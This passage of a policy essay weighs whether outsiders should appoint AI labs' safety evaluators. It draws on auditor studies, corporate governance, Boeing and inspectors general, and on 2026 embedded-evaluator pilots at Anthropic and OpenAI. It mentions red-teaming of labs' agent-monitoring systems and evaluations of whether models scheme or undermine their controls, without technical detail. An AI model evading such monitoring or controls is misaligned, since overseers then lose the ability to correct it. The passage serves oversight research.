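- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), when other plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned more.

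Under the old terms, auditors had apparently made up many of their numbers. At plants that still hired their own auditor, only 7% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. When the college engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Many plants paid less for an audit than the sampling would have cost.

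Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old terms falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to that average. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

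In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so a better class of auditor cannot explain the result. Much of the improvement came from the same firms, once they no longer had to please the plant to get its business. Supporters of outside hiring at labs usually make a different argument, that outsiders would pick different people.

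The main weakness is that the experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the re-checking all at once. Duflo and colleagues write that they cannot separate the effects, and they doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them. Without random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, even if their work was re-checked. Reported pollution at the plants on the new terms jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence that money had its own effect. But the bonuses started at all those plants at once, so another change at the same time might explain the jump.

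A lab could copy the re-checks without changing who hires anyone. An outsider would rerun a random fifth of the safety team's tests on the same version of the model. If a tester had softened ten results, the outsider would have an 89% chance of rerunning at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Models often answer the same question differently each time, so the outsider would have to repeat each test enough times to tell random variation from dishonest reporting. The re-checks also could not reveal that the team had left out a test.

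### Italian mayors and their auditors

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who appoints the auditor. Every Italian town must have auditors who review its budget and advise on it during a three-year term. Towns used to choose their own, but under a 2011 law, national officials began drawing names by lottery from a regional list. Each town switched when its current auditors' term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with towns still waiting.

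The lottery reduced auditors' ties to the towns they audited. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) reports that the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. The share who served a second term in the same town fell from 57% to 1%.

Vannutelli found that towns with a randomly drawn auditor put 9% more toward repaying debt and increased their net budget surplus by 8%, without cutting spending. They collected over 20% more property tax, mainly from buildings that had previously escaped it and not by raising rates. Mayors under closer supervision apparently became less willing to let voters avoid the tax.

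But *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform and found almost the opposite. Towns with randomly drawn auditors reported smaller surpluses and more signs of financial distress. The paper concluded that the old auditors had let towns make their accounts look too healthy. It tested this with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit should come first in many sets of genuine figures (1 is far more common than 9). After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to the expected pattern, and those regions also accounted for most of the fall in surpluses. Across Italy as a whole, the accounts' fit to the pattern did not change.

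So researchers have treated both a rise and a fall in surpluses as evidence that independent auditors work. The results may conflict partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Barone and colleagues included towns in self-governing regions that had not yet adopted the lottery, while Vannutelli left those regions out because they set their own fiscal rules. The size and even the direction of the effect on town finances remain in doubt, but who got the jobs clearly changed, since both teams found that reappointments almost disappeared.

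Anyone who had outsiders appoint a lab's safety team would face the same problem. If the new team reported twice as many dangerous behaviours as the old one, it could be because the models had got worse or because the team was reporting more honestly than the old one. Only a re-check like the one in Gujarat could show which explanation was right.

Vannutelli also examined why the lottery had an effect. The effect was stronger where the last auditor chosen by the town was in a first term, and so could still hope for a second, than where the auditor had no such hope. This suggests that incentives mattered, as in Gujarat. But in small towns most of the improvement came where the lottery selected someone new to auditing towns, which suggests that the change of people mattered too. Large towns could draw only experienced auditors, and they also improved.

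A more independent checker may know less about what they are checking. The gains were concentrated in places where the new auditor lived at least an hour's drive away, so some distance seems to help. But in a later summary, Vannutelli adds that the gains grew with the auditor's expertise, and describes a possible trade-off between bias and information. An auditor with no ties to the mayor may not know where to look for the town's problems. Similarly, someone from outside the AI safety community might be harder for a lab to influence but slower to see what is wrong with a test.

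The lottery removed both the mayor's choice of auditor and the auditor's hope of reappointment, so even this reform does not isolate the effect of the first appointment. A hiring panel would also have to judge who would be good at the job, which the lottery did not do. Many mayors disliked the lottery, and in 2019 large towns won back the right to name the head of their audit committee.

### Directors and executives whom the chief executive appointed

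Unlike outside auditors, safety staff work for the company they are checking. Research on company leadership is therefore a closer comparison, but it is weaker evidence because nobody has assigned directors to companies at random.

Economists have long suspected that legally independent directors may still feel they owe their seats to the chief executive. *Co-opted Boards*, by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, measured this with the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. A board of twelve with nine independent directors is 75% independent by the usual measure. But if five of those nine joined under the current chief executive, only four of the twelve, or 33%, are independent and were there before the chief executive took office. The second figure was a better predictor of how closely a board supervised its chief executive.

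When more of the board had joined after the chief executive took office, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. Pay was higher but not more closely tied to results, and the company invested more. The main weakness of this evidence is that successful chief executives stay longer, so more directors join during their tenure. Successful executives may also deserve higher pay and more trust, so some of the pattern could reflect success rather than weak supervision.

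The measure is also crude, because it relies on when a director arrived, which doesn't show who wanted the director or why. It would count Christiano among the directors who supervise less because Altman was already running the company when he joined, even though the OpenAI Foundation chose him partly for his readiness to disagree.

*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) extended the idea from the boardroom to senior executives. Companies whose chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to get caught. When the fraud was discovered, the chief executive was less likely to lose the job. Ties from earlier employers, education or clubs had no significant effect, so owing someone a job seems to have mattered more in these companies than knowing them socially.

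Researchers have records only of the frauds that somebody discovered. Suppose 10 of 100 companies with few such appointees commit fraud and five get caught, while 20 of 100 companies with many such appointees commit fraud and five get caught. The records would show five frauds in each group, although the second group committed twice as many. Khanna and colleagues therefore had to estimate how much fraud went undetected, and their result depends on those estimates. Causation could also run the other way, since a dishonest chief executive might appoint loyal people because a fraud is already under way.

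Executives who predate their chief executive may be the most relevant to safety staff, because they work under the person they might have to restrain. Landier and colleagues found that companies with fewer such executives had lower profits, and that their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. Acquisitions are a useful test because they are often the chief executive's personal project, as a launch may be at a lab. The pattern held after the economists accounted for the board's independence, so subordinates may restrain a boss in ways that directors do not.

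But a failing company often brings in a new chief executive who replaces the old team, so poor results could cause the shortage of executives who predate the boss rather than result from it. Those executives also know the company better, which could help them spot a bad acquisition even if they felt no more free to object.

### Safety committees in British factories

British factories seem at first to offer a direct comparison between safety representatives chosen by trade unions and those chosen in other ways. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) used a 1990 government survey of workplaces to compare injury rates in factories where a union picked all the employee members of the safety committee, factories where it picked some or none, and factories where management handled safety without consulting anyone.

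Nichols, Walters and Tasiran later repeated the analysis on almost the same data in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates* (2004). The table shows estimated injuries per 1,000 employees for factories with a committee that dealt only with safety and factories where management acted alone.

| Who chose the employee members | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
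|---|---|---|
| Unions chose all of them | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Unions chose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Unions chose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| No committee; management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |

Trade unions and the government widely repeated the original finding. *The Union Effect*, from Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, stated that employers with union safety committees had half the injury rate of those that managed safety alone, which is a fair reading of the first column. Britain's Health and Safety Commission later described the rate as 50% lower than average, but the manufacturing average was 5.3, so the 4.9 rate at employers with union committees was only about 8% lower.

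Even the original figures give little support to the idea that unions should choose committee members. Factories where unions chose every member had only 0.8 fewer injuries per 1,000 than those where unions chose none, and factories where unions chose some did worse than either. The large gap was between factories with a committee and those without one. The survey also did not establish who chose the members when unions didn't, so managers may have picked them or colleagues may have elected them.

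Most of that large gap disappeared when Nichols and colleagues repeated the work. They blamed the original method, which tried to estimate the effects of about 40 factors from 432 factories. Some categories contained only about a dozen factories, so small differences in sorting them could change the results. With fewer categories, the gap between consulting workers and not consulting them was 0.5 injuries per 1,000. In a 1998 survey, the gap was 0.7 by one method and 10 by another. The researchers concluded only that companies should not leave safety to management alone.

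Other analysts of the 1998 survey got conflicting results, and one pair found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had a say. Workers may report more accidents when someone will support them, and dangerous factories may be the most likely to set up a committee. Either would make a useful committee look harmful. If a lab's staff began to file more incident reports under an outside appointee, critics, and perhaps the lab's own executives, would probably misread the increase as evidence of harm.

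### How Boeing came to choose the regulator's representatives

Aircraft certification is a closer parallel to a lab that tests its own models, because the manufacturer employs many of the people who approve the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' engineers approve parts on its behalf. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and they dealt directly with its specialists, although the company paid them. In 2005 the FAA created a system that gives the authority to the company as a whole. Boeing received this authority in 2009 and then chose and managed the engineers itself.

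The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings from that sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

In September 2020 a US House committee reported several cases in which Boeing engineers acting for the FAA knew of a possible safety or certification problem and did not alert the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Critics of lab hiring fear that safety staff will likewise have doubts and keep quiet.

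However, this is a single case without a comparison group, and Boeing's control over appointments was one of many failures. The company had withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. At Boeing's urging, FAA managers had overruled FAA specialists whom Boeing had neither hired nor paid. US airlines also had an exceptionally good safety record in the 2010s, when manufacturers were already choosing the engineers under the new system.

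Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers still select the engineers, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one. The Act also prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with the engineers' work, and requires the FAA to assign its own advisers to the engineers.

Approval did not end Boeing's power over them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. A lab that let a regulator approve its head of preparedness would leave that person open to the same retaliation unless it also changed who set their pay.

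### Team B and the choice of people known to disagree

Outsiders can also be independent of an organisation and still mislead it. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, approved an experiment in which groups of outside experts challenged the agency's estimates of Soviet military power, which critics had for years called too optimistic. The outsiders saw the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts and wrote rival reports. The best-known group, now called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

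This design was promising by the standards of the research on dissent, because the members sincerely disagreed, had expertise and access, and did not depend on the CIA for their careers. But they were wrong on important points. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and it had fewer than half that many. When they found no evidence of an advanced Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that the system might already be in use.

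Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and intelligence analyst, later compared the declassified report with what historians had learned about Soviet forces. He concluded that Team B was wrong on the specific points where it tried to correct the CIA, always in the direction of exaggerating the threat. Anyone who knew how the organisers had picked the team could have predicted that direction. Two other outside groups studied narrower technical subjects, missile accuracy and air defence, and caused much less controversy.

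An outside body could also filter out dissent if it nominated only people who think AI is likely to kill everyone, as could a government that nominated only people who think the danger is imaginary.

Nominators could guard against this by choosing people who disagree with one another and checking how accurate their past forecasts were. They could also ask each appointee to write down, before testing starts, what result would persuade them that a model was safe. Someone who treats a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, as Team B did with the submarine system, would struggle to answer.

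### Inspectors general and the power to dismiss

US inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president appoints many of them, with the Senate's approval. A council made up largely of serving inspectors general recommends candidates, but the president does not have to choose them. By law, the choice should depend on integrity and ability, without regard to political affiliation.

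On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he did not. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could have dismissed them again after giving proper notice.

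These inspectors general lost their posts within a week of a hostile president taking office, despite outside recommendation, Senate approval and a legal duty to explain removals. The president could then nominate their replacements, and for the Labor Department he nominated a former Republican congressman. Ronald Reagan had removed every inspector general in 1981 and later reappointed several, which suggests that the weakness in these protections was old.

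Careful selection is still useful. Inspectors general investigated presidents' own agencies for decades, and most kept their jobs when a new president took office. But an inspector who has seen 17 colleagues removed at once may avoid the next awkward investigation, even if the original recommendation was good.

A lab's chief executive usually faces even fewer limits. OpenAI removed Madry without announcing it or waiting 30 days. Requiring the chief executive to notify the Safety and Security Committee would at least prevent a quiet removal. A rule stronger than the law on inspectors general would have to keep the adviser in the post, with full access to test results, until the committee agreed to the removal.

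### Applying the evidence to a lab

The strongest evidence that checkers' dependence on the people they check can distort their reports comes from Gujarat and Italy. Safety advisers at a lab are probably more dependent than the auditors in Gujarat were. An audit team there could work for up to 15 plants a year, so if it upset one, it would still have other clients. A safety adviser has one employer, which may provide their salary, shares and most of their professional reputation. Making advisers independent could therefore improve their reports more than it improved the auditors', though nobody has measured this.

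Another feature of the Gujarat experiment would be harder to reproduce. The auditors measured pollution against a limit that the plants had not set, whereas labs largely write their own thresholds. If an outside body chose the testers but left the thresholds to the company, the testers might accurately report that a dangerous model had passed, because the thresholds were too loose to catch the danger.

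The plants also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at roughly one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. OpenAI's executives faced no comparable penalty when two employees warned them about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Better reports would help more if they also went to someone with the power to stop a release, such as Kolter's committee.

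Most importantly, an auditor who records the true reading does not have to argue that the factory should close. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether outside appointees would report a test result honestly than of whether they would tell executives to cancel a launch. At Boeing the two overlapped, because reporting a problem could delay the aircraft. But safety staff may agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether to release it.

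Labs could test fairly cheaply whether testers are less honest when the lab hires them. Several labs could pay into a common fund and hire a group of experienced testers. Each tester would evaluate one model under a contract with the lab that built it and a similar model under a contract with the fund, in random order. The fund would choose the testers for its own contracts by lottery, and it alone would decide whether to rehire them. Other testers would then rerun a sample of the tests without knowing who had paid for them. If the same people reported fewer problems when the lab was their client, the labs would know that they could get more candid reports by changing who hires the testers, without looking for a different kind of person.

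## Outsiders placed inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, assessors employed elsewhere who work inside a lab with access to its systems, staff and documents. The lab's managers don't set their salaries, so their experience may show whether outsiders bring different views into a lab and whether they are freer to object than the lab's own staff.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the deal its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance with another director. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy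 employee, joined it that year. Her background in the AI safety community did not stop her from using the board's strongest power in November 2023, when she and three other directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. She lost her seat after he returned.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, picked the members of its AI ethics board. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Many of them were academics who did not depend on Axon for a living, so leaving was fairly easy. They achieved more by resigning than by voting, but their departure left Axon with fewer critics to consult.

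### The first pilots

METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026 to attack part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

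OpenAI let in METR and Redwood Research twice that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, two researchers, one from each organization, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found several flaws. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary and that they would not independently disclose what it removed.

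The other visit was for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The researchers could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Korbak, then their contact at OpenAI, had warned colleagues that METR would not see enough, and these limits suggest he was right.

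These pilots show that outside evaluators can gain access to labs and report faults. They are weaker evidence that the evaluators are independent, because a lab usually wants to know where its monitoring fails. A harder test would be telling a lab that it should not release its next model.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture and METR

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Within days Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work.

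Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Since December 2025, the two companies have also had a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* pointed out that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

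Invented numbers illustrate the letter's concern. Suppose the evaluation earns Accenture $5 million a year and the joint business earns it $100 million. A partner who reads a harsh draft report would have to worry about losing $105 million a year. Even if Anthropic never threatened anything, the partner might ask for softer wording.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers much better terms, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed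 and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could be as useful as the laptops, because an employee with a doubt about a model can mention it to someone who doesn't report to the employee's manager.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag that banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Banks also cannot choose their examiners, which is a more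 basic difference.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI published the terms it wanted before it named any embedded assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 22 September the company set out four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations.

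Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

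| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can block or limit publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not reported | Standards for reporting not settled | Not reported |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment for evaluations | METR assesses models, safety practices and risk management independently | Nobody can block; Anthropic can ask for narrow removals | Not reported |
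| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | Apollo and OpenAI agree on models, periods and questions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | Not stated in Transluce's announcement |
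| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no payment for evaluations | METR sets priorities within one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Goodfire plans to publish some findings | Not reported |

In every row the lab chose the organisation, so none of these arrangements shows what happens when outsiders choose. But the lab does not hold all five powers over the individual evaluator. Transluce picks its own staff, pays them and can dismiss them, while OpenAI can only approve or reject them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the grounds for screening, and does not list belief. OpenAI could still abuse the conflict-of-interest ground by applying it to years of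 public criticism, but a short written definition would prevent that.

The last column may matter most once an evaluator finds something serious. A lab that can end a visit at any time does not need a right to block the report, because it can stop the evaluator from gathering the evidence. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting only its Safety and Security Committee end an assessment early.

### Access to employees and Slack

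Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz noted that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest is an assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions.

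The limits on conversations with employees are the most relevant to dissent. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explained that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

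Suppose ten employees each know of a different problem with a model, and OpenAI approves four of them for interviews. Apollo finds evidence for two of those four problems in the training logs, and OpenAI confirms a third. The public would read about three problems and learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something else. The other six problems would stay hidden unless Apollo happened to find them in the data.

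OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, request statements about things they learn informally, and publish their findings once OpenAI has redacted confidential information. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes the company's protocols as a balance between deep access and the need for security and confidentiality.

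Some of this is reasonable. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and people who work on site often see secrets they did not ask about. Access to Slack would give an assessor much more information than a six-week review of alignment tests requires. The rule about confirming what employees say may even help some of them talk more freely, because a careless remark would not appear in a public report under OpenAI's name.

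But the security argument doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose whom Apollo interviews. Apollo's staff could sign the same confidentiality agreement whether or not OpenAI had approved the engineers they talked to. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect but has encouraged its staff to talk to METR. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get any information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to justify keeping Apollo away from a particular employee.

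OpenAI's terms are still better than its earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the restrictions in the table, and can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give the Safety and Security Committee an unredacted version. The committee has depended on OpenAI's managers for much of its information, so a report by people those managers can't fire could be valuable even if the public sees only part of it.

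### Who chooses under the accord and state laws

AI labs still choose their own outside assessors under the White House accord of 29 September. Its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, and NPR's account mentions no outside body that would appoint one. OpenAI picked all four assessors for its November agreements itself, and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

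Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. Under that wording, the developer hires the auditor, so a lab that dislikes one auditor's report could presumably look for a gentler auditor the following year, as factories in Gujarat could before researchers assigned their auditors at random. Unlike a voluntary accord, the law does guarantee that an audit takes place.

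California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit, and it lets developers choose the third parties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, so these companies also have to find their own evaluators.

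A legislature could change this without a large new agency by requiring labs to pay into a fund and having a regulator assign auditors from an approved list. Illinois would only need to change the rule in its law about who hires the auditor.

### The careers and funding of the evaluators

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that if labs hire too many people from one small community, evaluators from the same community may share its blind spots. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who led the project and then founded METR, had also worked at OpenAI. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI to a committee of that board.

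METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, the Berkeley centre that also helps with Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships and hosts some lab staff. It also disclosed that some people on one of its evaluation projects had "close personal relationships" with staff at AI companies. Apollo's chief executive went through MATS, and Balesni left Apollo for OpenAI. Apollo is now assessing OpenAI, with which it has also done joint research on preventing and detecting scheming.

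The other two assessors, Transluce and Goodfire, differ somewhat. Transluce's founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, came from university research at Berkeley and MIT. Goodfire is a business. Its co-founder Tom McGrath previously worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic invested in the company in 2025. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which makes it an odd choice of assessor.

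Several of these organisations also share donors with the programmes that train lab staff. Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has given grants to Apollo and Redwood. METR received money through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts model access and free usage from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

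It would be hard to find skilled evaluators without such ties. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Of the evaluators the two labs have chosen, Accenture seems the least connected to the AI safety community, but it has the clearest commercial conflict of interest. A lab that rejected everyone with either kind of tie would have few candidates left.

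Evaluators don't build the models, so they could still attract objectors from the same community who would never apply to a lab. Benton left Anthropic for METR because he wanted to hold AI companies accountable, and critics who tell people to refuse lab jobs recommend independent evaluators as an alternative. In the earlier invented example, 10% of objectors applied to the lab. If 30% applied to an evaluator and the other rates stayed the same, nine objectors and 32 others would remain, so objectors would make up 22% of the group instead of 9%. Nobody has published a survey of evaluators' views on frontier development, so the real effect is unknown.

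### Dependence on the next invitation

Sharing a background with a company's staff may matter less when the company doesn't control an evaluator's pay and job. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them. If a METR researcher tells OpenAI that its model is unsafe, OpenAI cannot cut the researcher's salary or reassign them. Even if the researcher trained with OpenAI's staff, they might find it easier to be blunt than those staff do.

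Evaluation organisations are less free to criticise AI companies than their individual staff are. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free access give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with AI companies. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027, but the two have not settled the details, and a harsh report in January could make that visit less likely. The Italian auditors chosen by mayors were in a similar position during their first term.

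The lab can also make an evaluator's work harder after letting it in. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, had to reduce the scope of its work, and ended up with four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms.

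Donor funding helps evaluators refuse bad terms, but they still depend on labs for access. METR could pay its staff for years without OpenAI's help, but it could not examine OpenAI's training runs from outside the company. To protect an evaluator from the threat of losing access, a lab could promise three years of it at the start, with a fixed minimum time for each assessment, and let the Safety and Security Committee decide on renewals. An evaluator that published an unwelcome finding in the first year might then still have access in the second.

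### Why evaluators still need dissenting employees

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood began reviewing the monitoring system about a week after the attack. Outsiders can confirm a problem with more authority than a junior employee, but they often arrive after someone inside has noticed it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments partly for this reason, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, eventually to a government. These measures would shorten the delay. But even a permanent evaluator would miss most of the small choices that engineers make each day, such as which odd result to follow up before a deadline.

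Employees can also withhold their work. If the only three people who understand a safeguard refuse to call it finished, managers may have to postpone the launch or explain why they are going ahead without their approval. An embedded evaluator has no task in the launch plan, so managers can read the evaluator's objection and still release the model on time. The evaluator's main advantage is that they can tell the public what happened, which an employee could do only at great risk to their job.

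Employees and outside evaluators work best together. An employee might tell an evaluator that the team stopped running a certain test in May. The evaluator could then ask for the records and publish the result without naming the employee, and the company would have to answer a documented finding instead of dismissing one person's opinion. METR's terms at Anthropic seem to allow this. At OpenAI, an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list would have to approach Apollo knowing that the company would hear about it. After the dismissals of October 2026, that employee might well decide to say nothing, and Apollo would not know which records to request.
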